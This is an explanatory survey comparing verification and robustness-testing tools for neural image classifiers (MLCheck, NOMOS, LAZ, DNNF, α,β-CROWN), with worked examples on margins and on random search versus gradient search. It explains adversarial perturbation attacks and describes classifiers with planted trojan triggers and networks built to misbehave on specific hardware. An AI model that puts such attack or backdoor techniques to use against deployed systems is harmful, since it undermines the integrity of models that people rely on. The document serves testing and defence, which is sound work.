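# Specialised verification and robustness tools for image classifiers, compared with general model testing

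## Image classifiers, robustness and the two kinds of checking tool

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "airplane". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure has fitted to example pictures. A well-known weakness is that someone with access to the network can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a viewer to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to make such pictures.

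Engineers can check for this sort of failure with two kinds of tool. A general testing framework, such as the one *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes, accepts any kind of model and any property its user can write down, and searches for an input that breaks the property. Such frameworks developed from ordinary software testing, which *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines as any activity that aims to detect differences between existing and required behaviour. A specialised verifier accepts only neural networks, or only pictures, and uses their particular structure to prove that a failure cannot happen, or to find one.

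### From pixels to scores

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels with three brightness values each (red, green and blue), so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The input dimension is the number of these values that a checker may vary. With 256 brightness levels per value, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures of this size. That number has about 7,400 digits, so there are far too many pictures to test one by one. Pictures of this size are also small compared with the input to VGG-16, an older classifier for ordinary photographs, which takes about 150,000 values.

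A classifier is then a function $f$ from a list of $n$ numbers to a list of scores, one per class, and the label $F(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The standard case in the verification literature is the feed-forward ReLU network, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write out layer by layer. In slightly compressed notation:

$$z_1 = x, \qquad z_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i z_i + b_i), \qquad f(x) = W_{l-1} z_{l-1} + b_{l-1}$$

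Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector $b_i$, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The final layer skips the ReLU and returns the scores. Without ReLUs, the whole network would be a single linear function, which is trivial to analyse. ReLUs make the network linear only for a given pattern of units that are "on" (positive) and "off", and $k$ units allow up to $2^k$ patterns. The number of possible patterns causes nearly all the difficulty of checking these networks exactly.

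### Local robustness and the margin

Nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a cat", so nobody can check a classifier against one. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give this as the reason why research on verification has centred on a humbler property, local robustness, which needs no definition of a cat:

$$\forall x': \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') = F(x)$$

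In words, every picture $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ (the perturbation radius) of the given picture $x$ gets the same label as $x$. The distance is usually the largest change to any single value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets every value move by up to eight brightness steps at once. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead counts the pixels that change and lets each of those change freely, which suits a picture with a few corrupted pixels.

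The property is local, meaning that it concerns one picture, so a network can be robust at 99 pictures and fragile at the hundredth. Global robustness would cover every input, but according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), global verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can, and people usually estimate global robustness by checking many pictures one at a time. The formula compares $F(x')$ with the model's own label for $x$, so a classifier that misreads a stop sign still passes if it gives the same wrong label after every allowed change to the pixels. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, excludes such cases. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines it, a test picture counts only if the classifier labels it correctly and the method certifies it at radius $\varepsilon$.

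Tools seldom work with labels directly, because a label jumps abruptly and a score moves smoothly. They work with the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. For a correct class $y$ and a rival $y'$, the quantity of interest is the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed region:

$$m(y') = \min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \; \big( f(x')_{y} - f(x')_{y'} \big)$$

If $m(y')$ is positive for every rival, the label holds.

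A toy example has a two-pixel image, $x = (0.8, 0.3)$, and a network that scores class A as $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and class B as $\max(0, x_2 - x_1 + 0.2)$. At $x$ the scores are 0.5 and 0, so the margin is 0.5. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the worst an attacker can do is darken the bright pixel and brighten the dark one, giving $(0.7, 0.4)$. The scores there are 0.3 and 0, so the smallest margin is 0.3 and the label cannot change. If each pixel can change by up to 0.25, the attacker can reach $(0.55, 0.55)$, where A scores 0 and B scores 0.2, so the label changes. The break-even radius is 0.2. The worst point is easy to find by hand with two pixels, but with 3,072 pixel values the region has $2^{3072}$ corners, and in a deep network the worst point need not be at a corner.

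Attacks and proofs are also related through the margin. Any picture that an attacker tries gives a margin at or above the minimum, while a proof gives a number that the margin cannot fall below. Li and colleagues describe the two as over-estimating and under-estimating the same thing. The question of robustness is settled if an attack pushes the margin below zero or a proof gives a lower bound above zero, and otherwise remains open.

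### What each answer entitles the user to conclude

A counterexample is the easiest result to trust. It is a concrete image $x'$ inside the allowed region that the model labels differently from the original, and the user can confirm this by running the model on it, regardless of how the tool found it or how good the tool is. A search that finds no counterexample within its budget does not show that none exists.

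A proof covers every picture in the region, including those that no attack has yet found. It applies only to the chosen picture, radius and notion of distance, and normally to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks that exploit such differences to misbehave only in a particular hardware and software environment. This is a serious objection where somebody might plant a backdoor, but it seems a much smaller worry for an honestly trained network with a comfortable margin.

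Statistical guarantees come in two sorts that are easily confused. One concerns a proportion, which Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines as the probability that the label stays the same after a random change drawn from a stated distribution. Suppose a tool draws 10,000 random changes and none of them alters the label. If a fraction $p$ of changes altered the label, the chance of drawing none of those would be $(1-p)^{10000}$, which falls below one in a thousand once $p$ exceeds about 0.07%. The user can therefore conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that fewer than about 7 in 10,000 changes of that kind alter the label. This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels, which is a large part of why sampling works on large images. However, it does not rule out a counterexample. Zhao replies that a worst-case answer is often unnecessary in benign settings,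 and that safety engineers want an acceptably small failure rate anyway. That is a fair argument for changes such as rain on a lens, but not for attacks, because attackers do not choose changes at random.

The other kind of tool produces a worst-case certificate with a stated chance of being wrong. Randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), classifies many noisy copies of a picture and derives a radius within which no change can flip the majority vote. Because the method relies on sampling, the certificate may be wrong, with a probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network.

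The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the possible outcomes as "a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result". Inconclusive results are common for large networks.

### Sound, complete, black-box, white-box

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every case, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness alone can be just as uninformative. Szász and colleagues define a tool as complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true, and they note that an attack program that returns "true" each time its search fails would qualify.

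Verification that is both sound and complete takes a lot of computation. Deciding local robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete method would. Most practical verifiers therefore start with a sound but incomplete step, typically bound propagation, which computes limits on the scores layer by layer. They do further computation only on the cases this step leaves undecided.

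The word "sound" means different things in different communities. Sharma and colleagues call MLCheck sound, meaning that every counterexample it reports is a real one on the model under test. A verifier is sound if every property it proves does hold, but MLCheck gives no proofs for the model under test.

The remaining pair of terms, white-box and black-box, describes a tool's access to the model. A white-box tool reads the weights and can compute gradients, which show how each score responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box tool can only submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST further separates black-box attacks that receive the scores from those that receive only the final label. The label alone is much less informative, because it stays the same as the margin shrinks, until the margin is gone. MLCheck uses black-box access to the model under test, but it also trains a small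 surrogate model and analyses that with white-box access.

### Three ways of specialising

Sharma and colleagues complain that existing techniques "are restricted to either a single model type or a single property". For image classifiers, it helps to consider a third kind of restriction, on the input. A tool can be restricted in any of these ways without being restricted in the others.

Some tools restrict the model type, accepting only neural networks, so that they can exploit layers, weights and the on/off structure of ReLUs. These tools can still check a range of properties. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verification problem as a network plus a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and local robustness is just one property that can be expressed this way. Other tools restrict the property and build the whole search around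 one question. The fairness tester Aequitas, which Sharma and colleagues compared with MLCheck, works on any type of model but looks only for pairs of people whom the model treats differently because of a sensitive attribute such as gender.

Tools that accept only images rely on facts about images. *FocusBranch*, for example, treats the three colour values of a pixel as a unit. When only a set number of pixels may change, it can calculate in closed form how much changing each pixel could worsen the value of a linear function of the image. *PRoA* (2022) estimates how often the label stays the same under "functional" changes, such as rotations, which move the whole image in a coordinated way. It does this without examining the model's internals.

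| Tool | Models | Properties | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCheck | any supervised model | any non-statistical property | any, in principle |
| Aequitas | any classifier | individual fairness | records with a sensitive attribute |
| α,β-CROWN | neural networks | input and output conditions in a standard format | any |
| *PRoA* | any classifier | share of changes that keep the label | pictures |
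| *FocusBranch* | neural networks | local robustness | pictures |

Many image verifiers are general neural-network verifiers. Their methods were developed around image classifiers because these were known to be fragile and had standard test sets, but their input format is not specific to images. They read queries in a common language, VNN-LIB, which consists of declarations and arithmetic constraints. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends it to queries about several networks at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists image classifiers with 3,072 or 9,408 inputs, an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 and a sentence classifier with 30. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, was entered in every benchmark.

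How much performance do tools lose by being general, and which of the three restrictions accounts for the difference? Performance here means the share of cases that a tool settles within a time limit, or the number of real failures it finds for a given effort. There is good reason to expect some loss. Sharma and colleagues disclaim general applicability to image classifiers, because thousands of features would overwhelm the solver inside MLCheck. But comparing MLCheck with α,β-CROWN on a photograph would not show which restriction accounts for the difference, because the tools differ in several ways at once. α,β-CROWN reads the weights and computes bounds on a graphics processor, while MLCheck does not read the weights and passes logical formulas to a general-purpose solver. Neither uses the fact that its input is a picture.

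## Controlled experiments with general testing frameworks

Most published experiments with general frameworks compare them with each other or with tools that specialise in one property, such as fairness. Few use images, and most of those images are small. The experiments are still informative because some vary one restriction at a time.

### Random tests against a written property

These frameworks descend from property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes such a test as having a property that should be true of every input, a generator that supplies inputs, and an oracle that decides whether each input passes. One such property is that reversing a list twice restores it. If a developer mistakenly writes that reversing any list once leaves it unchanged, QuickCheck reports a short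 counterexample, such as the list [0, 1].

Many properties apply only to certain inputs, so they need a precondition. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) gives the general form:

$$\forall x \in X:\; pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the program, $pre$ is the precondition and $P$ is the relation that should hold between input and output. The set $X$ is usually too large to check in full, so the tool checks a sample. Testers often write the precondition as an "assume" statement and the requirement as an "assert" statement. For local robustness, a tester would assume that every pixel of $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the same pixel in $x$, and assert that the two images get the same label. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, with each pixel free to move by 0.25, about 2% of the allowed changes flip the label.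 A hundred random tests would therefore have about an 87% chance of finding a counterexample.

Preconditions are awkward for random testing. The manual for Hypothesis, the Python counterpart of QuickCheck, describes a filter on the generator and an `assume()` call that discards unsuitable cases inside the test. *Rejection Sampling in Hypothesis* (2021) explains that a filter conceptually keeps drawing until the condition holds. This works well for even numbers, since half of all integers pass. A filter will almost never find an image whose 3,072 pixel values all lie within 8/255 of those in a given picture, because each random value passes with a probability of roughly 6% and all 3,072 must pass together, so the tester has to write a generator that draws directly from the allowed region.

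Generating inputs that meet a precondition is easy when the precondition only limits each pixel to a range of values, but it can be hard for other preconditions. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes building generators as a challenging part of the process that the field is trying to automate. Language models can now do some of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent inferred properties and wrote tests for 100 popular Python packages, and manual review found 56% of its bug reports valid. Those packages were ordinary software, though, where documentation can support a bug report, whereas nobody has documented what a classifier should do with each image.

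### MLCheck: a solver applied to an imitation

MLCheck needs no generator from the user. It hands the precondition to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, so that an "assume" statement narrows the search instead of throwing away draws. The solver needs a formula, and Sharma and colleagues obtain one from the surrogate in six steps:

1. MLCheck draws random inputs, submits them to the model and records its predictions.
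2. It trains a surrogate on these pairs. The user chooses between a decision tree and a small ReLU network, which by default has two hidden layers of ten units.
3. It translates the surrogate into a formula, and adds the assumption and the negation of the assertion.
4. The solver Z3 looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any solution is an input on which the surrogate breaks the property.
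5. MLCheck runs that input on the real model. If the real model breaks the property too, the input goes into the test suite.
6. If the real model behaves correctly, the input and the real prediction become extra training data. After collecting several of these false alarms, MLCheck retrains the surrogate and starts again from step 3.

The loop stops when it reaches the number of samples set by the user. MLCheck gets several counterexamples from one surrogate by adding constraints that rule out the solutions it has already found.

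For a ReLU unit with incoming value $a$ and outgoing value $b$, the formula contains

$$(a < 0 \wedge b = 0) \;\vee\; (a \ge 0 \wedge b = a)$$

Each "or" is a choice that Z3 may have to explore, so the default 20-unit surrogate allows up to about a million combinations. Sharma and colleagues also restrict the surrogate's weights to values between −10 and 10 with three decimal places, because multiplying real numbers slows Z3 down. This rounding cannot produce a false report, since step 5 checks every candidate on the real model. Checking fairness takes more computation than checking a property of single inputs, because it compares the predictions for two people, so the formula needs two copies of the surrogate.

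If Z3 finds no solution to the formula, the surrogate satisfies the property, but the model under test may still violate the property on inputs where the two models differ.

### MLCheck against fairness testers

Sharma and colleagues ran MLCheck on 56 models from 24 data sets, repeating each experiment 20 times. The fairness experiments are the most relevant to what a tool loses by being general, because they compared MLCheck with tools built specifically to test fairness. In these experiments, the models predicted income (the Adult data set, 13 features) or credit risk (German credit, 22 features). A failure was a pair of people who differ only in gender and receive different predictions.

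The competitors were Aequitas and Symbolic Generation (SG). Like MLCheck, SG passes decision trees to a solver, but it analyses only some paths through the tree, whereas MLCheck encodes the whole tree. The table gives the mean number of unfair pairs each tool found, using the better of the two surrogates for MLCheck.

| Model under test | Adult: MLCheck | Adult: SG | Adult: Aequitas | Credit: MLCheck | Credit: SG | Credit: Aequitas |
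|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 102 (tree) | 30 | 91 | 145 (tree) | 63 | 63 |
| Decision tree | 214 (tree) | **225** | 112 | 396 (tree) | 239 | 19 |
| Naive Bayes | 70 (network) | 24 | 0 | 39 (network) | 3 | 0 |
| Random forest | 166 (tree) | 20 | 158 | 155 (tree) | **251** | 10 |
| Fairness-aware 1 | 6 (network) | did not run | did not run | 20 (network) | did not run | did not run |
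| Fairness-aware 2 | 81 (tree) | 4 | 1 | 121 (tree) | 3 | 2 |

According to the paper's text, MLCheck leads in every case except the random forest on Adult. In the paper's tables, however, MLCheck leads there too, and SG leads for the decision tree on Adult and the random forest on Credit. The decision tree result is close to a tie, since the gap of 11 pairs is smaller than MLCheck's standard error of 20, but SG clearly leads on Credit.

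Two of MLCheck's ten wins came by default, because neither competitor could read the format of the first fairness-aware model. Counting only the better surrogate's result in each case also slightly overstates MLCheck's performance, since a user would have to guess which one to choose. The tree alone beats both specialised tools in seven of the twelve cases, and the network alone in five. The results are still good evidence that a tool can accept any property without performing worse than tools that accept only one. The running times also support this, as SG was only slightly faster on some tasks and Aequitas was considerably slower on the harder ones.

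In their second set of experiments, Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that sort entities from an encyclopaedia database into categories, looking for contradictions such as an actor who is not a person. Each entity was a list of 50 numbers. They compared MLCheck with Hypothesis, a random testing tool, which had no precondition to satisfy. Of the 36 tasks, both tools found violations in 12, MLCheck alone found them in 5, and neither found any in 19. In the 12 tasks where both tools found violations, Hypothesis succeeded in all 20 runs, so random search can cope with a fair number of inputs when violations are common.

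### Ten-by-ten digits with a planted trigger

The only pictures in the MLCheck study are handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Sharma and colleagues planted a "trojan" in each classifier. They added training pictures in which a few pixels in the upper left corner had fixed values (the trigger) and the label was always the attacker's target, for example "4". The property under test was that every input with the trigger gets the target label:

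$$\forall x:\; (x_i = t_i \text{ for every trigger pixel } i) \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = z$$

A violation of this property is an input on which the attack fails, which is unusual for a bug because it benefits the classifier's owner. Finding violations is still a reasonable search problem, and its difficulty can be adjusted, since adding more poisoned pictures to the training data makes the trigger more reliable and violations rarer. The 32 tasks covered every combination of four triggers, two target labels, two network architectures and two amounts of poisoned data (1,000 or 10,000 pictures).

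With the neural surrogate, MLCheck found a violation in every run of all 32 tasks. With the decision tree, it found violations in only 4 of the 16 easier tasks, in at most a fifth of the runs, and in none of the 16 harder ones. The solver was the same, so the results differed because of how well each surrogate imitated the classifier. A decision tree tests one pixel per branch, while a neural network adds up weighted contributions from all 100 pixels, as the classifier under test also does.

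Hypothesis produced no tests and typically stopped after about 40 minutes with the error "Unable to satisfy assumptions". Sharma and colleagues suspect that 100 inputs were too many for it, but the precondition is a more likely cause. According to the Hypothesis manual page *Details and advanced features*, this error appears when too few of the generated examples pass the assumption. If a pixel can take 256 values and Hypothesis draws them evenly, a two-pixel trigger comes up about once in 65,000 draws and a seven-pixel trigger practically never. The release notes of Hypothesis (2026) describe more tolerance for slow preconditions, but the tool still stops at 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases pass, so a current version would probably fail in the same way. A generator that writes the trigger into the image and randomises only the remaining pixels would avoid the error. The paper does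 not report trying one, so the failure is weak evidence about random testing on images.

The better evidence comes from adaptive random testing, which chooses each new input to be far from the earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues wrote a prototype for this one property, using straight-line distance between pictures. It found violations in at least some runs on 13 of the 16 easier tasks, and ran much faster than MLCheck with the neural surrogate, which has to be trained first. On the harder tasks, where violations were rare, it found none with 100 inputs, whereas a guided search succeeded.

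It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary image classifiers. Besides their disclaimer about thousands of features, Sharma and colleagues note that the depth of the model under test does not matter, because only the surrogate is turned into a formula. But the surrogate still needs one input per pixel value. If its first layer has ten units, that layer needs 1,000 weights for a 10 by 10 picture, about 31,000 for a 32 by 32 colour picture, and 1.5 million for the input to VGG-16. The surrogate would also have to imitate a much more complicated function, starting from random inputs that look like television static. It could match the classifier perfectly on those inputs and still be useless on real photographs.

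MLCheck with the neural surrogate scored 100% on every task, and the study used only one picture size, so we cannot tell where its performance would start to fall. The experiments also did not require counterexamples to look like digits. Sharma and colleagues switched off the option that keeps feature values within the range of the training data, so some of the violations may have had pixel values that no real picture contains.

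The comparison included no image verifiers, which mostly check local robustness rather than the trojan property. A specialised verifier for trojans did exist, although the paper states that there are no specialised testing tools for them. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) had introduced NPAQ, which estimates how many inputs satisfy a property such as "has the trigger and gets the target label", with a stated bound on the error. MLCheck's 10 by 10 digits come from the same work. NPAQ accepts only binarized networks, whose weights take two values, so it could not have run on the same classifiers unmodified. But MLCheck accepts any model, so the two tools could have been compared on binarized classifiers, which would have been more informative about images than the comparison with Hypothesis.

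### NOMOS: properties that relate several inputs

The later framework NOMOS is closer to classical property-based testing and uses neither a surrogate nor a solver. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to test k-safety properties, which take $k$ runs of the model to check. "If an applicant's income rises, the bank should not withdraw the loan" is a 2-safety property, and so is local robustness. The user writes conditions on the inputs, Python code that calls the model, and a condition on the outputs. NOMOS turns these into a test program that draws an input from a given source, transforms it as specified, runs the model and checks the result. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which is useful because the tester only needs to know how the outputs should relate, not the right output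 for each input.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models of tabular data, images, speech, hotel reviews and simulated robots. NOMOS ran 5,000 tests per property and found violations of 26 properties. Only one property concerned images. It required a classifier that labels a blurred MNIST digit correctly to also label the sharp original correctly. The classifier tested was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 98% accuracy. NOMOS found an average of 15.6 distinct violations of this property over ten repetitions. It found 3,288 violations of the four hotel-review properties combined.

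A violation here requires the classifier to misread the sharp digit, and at 98% accuracy it misreads only about 100 in 5,000. Around 16 violations is a substantial share of those, so the gap should not be read as a weakness on images. The ordinary accuracy test had already counted every one of these pictures as an error. NOMOS adds that the classifier reads them correctly once they are blurred, which may help a developer find the cause but does not reveal any new failing picture.

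NOMOS also avoids the problem of many inputs here, because it does not search among pixel values. It applies one fixed transformation to digits from the test set. The MNIST test set has 10,000 pictures, so a plain loop over them would find every violation of this property in the set. Apart from the classifier's running time, the time per test hardly depends on the number of pixels. However, NOMOS with this generator does not test the pictures in between, which are the ones an attacker would use. The test generator is replaceable, and Christakis and colleagues mention better input generation as future work.

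### Cheaper tests from LAZ and TestifAI

Christakis and colleagues found that calling the model takes up between 93% and 99% of the time in a NOMOS run. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes an extension named LAZ that reduces the number of calls. Before each call, LAZ checks whether the answer could still affect the outcome of the test. In the paper's example, a simulated lunar lander plays ten easy and ten hard games and should win at least as many easy games as hard ones. If it has won six hard games and two easy ones, with three easy games left, it can win at most five easy games, so the property has already failed and LAZ skips the remaining games.

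On the blur property, LAZ can skip classifying the blurred digit whenever the classifier gets the sharp one right, because the property then holds whatever the result for the blurred one. LAZ tries both call orders on a small share of the tests and keeps the faster one. With two calls per test and 98% accuracy, this can save at most just under half of the calls, and Isychev and colleagues report saving 46.8% on MNIST. The analysis took a third of the testing time on MNIST, by far the largest share among the seven benchmarks. Across all 32 properties, LAZ raised the number of tests per second by a median of 33%, ranging from 2% slower to 60% faster. It found the same number of bugs as NOMOS for the same number of tests.

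LAZ does this with interval arithmetic, computing the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in the test program. Bound propagation applies the same idea inside the network, whereas LAZ assumes only that the digit classifier could return any digit from 0 to 9. This keeps LAZ general, but it can reduce the computation that tests need without making them any better at finding rare failures.

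Most later work on general frameworks has pursued goals other than larger search spaces. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, extends NOMOS to models that translate code between programming languages, with 38 properties. TestifAI, a framework for image and language classifiers by Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), estimates robustness to combinations of changes. An invented example is a picture that is rotated, dark and noisy at once. TestifAI tests changes singly and in pairs, then predicts the results for combinations of three and four. Across five classification tasks, its robustness estimates were off by less than 7% overall, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. That trade-off may suit a developer who wants a robustness figure for many conditions. However, the predictions are not counterexamples, and they do not cover changes outside the tester's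 list.

None of the papers on MLCheck, NOMOS and LAZ compares its tool with an image verifier. The nearest comparisons come from two studies of other general tools.

### General program verifiers on network code

A neural network is a computer program, so in principle a general program verifier can prove things about it. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight leading verifiers for C programs. They wrote 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five definite verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues note that specialised verifiers can check robustness on networks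 with more than a million neurons.

Despite this poor result, program verifiers do account for rounding. The function SoftSign, $x / (|x| + 1)$, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and a slightly smaller number at 15.000003. A verifier that assumes exact numbers would certify that the function never decreases, while a program verifier can find the counterexample. The tools are also improving. These tasks have been part of the yearly competition for program verifiers since its 2026 edition, which gives developers a reason to work on them. For now, few people who need a proof about an image classifier would choose a program verifier.

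### A fuzzer and gradient attacks on the same networks

The most useful direct comparison is *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021). Adversarial attacks are fast on large networks because they follow gradients, but they accept only robustness properties. The paper's tool, DNNF, removes that limit by rewriting other properties as robustness problems.

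Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a drone from a camera picture of 200 by 200 grey pixels. It returns a steering angle $\theta$ and a probability of collision $p$. The property is that whenever $p$ is at most 0.1, the angle stays within 5 degrees of straight ahead. DNNF negates the property and splits the result into cases, one for a sharp turn in each direction. For each case it attaches a few extra units to the end of the network. For a turn beyond +5 degrees, and ignoring what happens exactly at the boundary, they compute

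$$s = \max(0,\; p - 0.1) + \max(0,\; 5 - \theta)$$

The sum $s$ is zero exactly when both conditions for a violation hold. The extended network outputs "violation" if $s$ is zero and "no violation" otherwise, which makes it a two-class classifier. An unmodified attack can then find a violation by finding a picture that changes the label. The rewriting works for any property that combines linear inequalities over inputs and outputs with "and" and "or". Shriver and colleagues found that this covered all the properties in 16 of the 17 benchmarks they looked at.

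They then ran five gradient-based attacks and a fuzzer, TensorFuzz, on the same rewritten problems, with a limit of one hour each. A fuzzer makes random changes to inputs and checks the results. TensorFuzz is specific to neural networks, but it can test any property for which someone writes an oracle, and it does not use gradients.

TensorFuzz found more violations than any of the attacks did on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 5 inputs. It found none in 100 problems on DAVE, a pair of networks that steer a car from images with 30,000 values. Three of the attacks, BIM, PGD and FGSM, found 74, 73 and 69. Four specialised verifiers of the time found 33 between them, all on the smaller of the two networks, but verifiers have since improved so much that this figure is a poor guide to current ones.

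Shriver and colleagues attribute the fuzzer's failure to the much larger input space. That is probably most of the explanation, since random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel each other out, but their results show that it cannot be all of it. On 20 properties of MNIST classifiers, which have 784 inputs, TensorFuzz, BIM and PGD found a violation every time. Those properties covered every possible picture, including pure noise, and required the scores of two digits always to be closer to each other than to the score of a third. Violations of such a requirement are presumably very common. The DAVE properties allowed only small changes to a given picture, which leaves far fewer violations to find by chance. Local robustness has the same restriction, although DAVE returns a steering angle rather than a label.

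Search without gradients can work very well on networks with few inputs. The sampling method in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) found most of the known failures in ACAS Xu orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify, in one case after 36 samples on average. The paper leaves tests on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 for future work.

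The DNNF study also helps separate the effects of the three restrictions from the previous section. The attacks stayed fast on large networks while accepting almost any property. Like MLCheck's success against the fairness testers, this indicates that a tool loses little by accepting many properties. The attacks that beat TensorFuzz by 74 to 0 owed their advantage on DAVE to access to the network's gradients, and they make no use of the fact that their input is an image.

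## Theory of search: what is lost without gradients as images grow

A simplified classifier shows why random changes like TensorFuzz's do so badly on large images, and how much of the lost performance a tool can recover without reading the weights.

### A score that adds up its pixels

Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values, the weights all have the same size $w$ but differ in sign, and each pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each pixel's change lowers the margin by $\varepsilon w$, so the total drop is $\varepsilon w d$.

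A random tester instead draws each pixel's change evenly from the range between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The average effect on the margin is zero, because increases and decreases cancel out. A single draw has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, and $d$ independent draws give the margin a standard deviation of $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d/3}$. The number of standard deviations between the average and the worst case is therefore

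$$\frac{\varepsilon w d}{\varepsilon w \sqrt{d/3}} = \sqrt{3d}$$

| Inputs | Example | Distance to the worst case, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 3.9 |
| 100 | MLCheck's shrunken digits | 17 |
| 784 | MNIST digits at full size | 48 |
| 3,072 | 32 by 32 colour picture | 96 |
| 30,000 | DAVE | 300 |
| 150,528 | VGG-16 | 672 |

If half of the worst-case fall is enough to change the label, about one random test in 40 finds a failure when there are 5 inputs. With 100 inputs, fewer than one in a billion billion does, and with 3,072 inputs random testing has practically no chance of finding one. Moving every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ up or down at random helps only a little, since the ratio of the worst-case fall to a typical random one becomes $\sqrt{d}$, which is still 55 for 3,072 inputs. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, so a tool that can compute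 it gets the sign of every weight at once and reaches the worst case in one step, whatever the size of the image.

Equal weights are the hardest case for random testing. If only 100 of the 3,072 pixel values affected the margin, the ratio would be 17 instead of 96. The ratio depends on how many pixels affect the score, and for an image classifier that is usually a large share of them.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the growth of the worst case with $d$ to explain why classifiers are fragile, because many invisible changes add up to one large change in the score. Their gradient attack, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, made an ordinary digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered pictures. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise. Training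 on pictures altered by the attack lowered the rate to 17.9%.

Real networks, however, are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced straight lines from pictures to their adversarial versions and found that the network crosses from one linear region to another more often in those directions than in random ones. This contradicts the assumption that a picture and its adversarial version share one linear region. The $\sqrt{3d}$ rule is therefore a guide to how the difficulty grows, but it cannot predict how many tests a particular network will need.

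### The price of a gradient

A black-box tool that receives scores can estimate a gradient by finite differences. It runs the model once on the original picture, then once more for each pixel value, changing that value slightly and measuring how much the score changes. For a picture with $d$ pixel values, this takes $d + 1$ model runs, which is 3,073 for a 32 by 32 colour picture and 150,529 for the input to VGG-16. A white-box tool gets the same information from one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back through the layers to the pixels. The backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as the forward pass, and this multiple does not grow with the number of pixels.

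Without gradients, a tester who sees scores can still search far more effectively than one who samples blindly. In the linear example, the tester can try $+\varepsilon$ on each pixel in turn, keep it if the margin falls, and otherwise use $-\varepsilon$. This finds the worst case in about $d$ runs, whereas blind sampling would almost never find it. A tester who sees only labels cannot use this method, because it requires measuring the margin.

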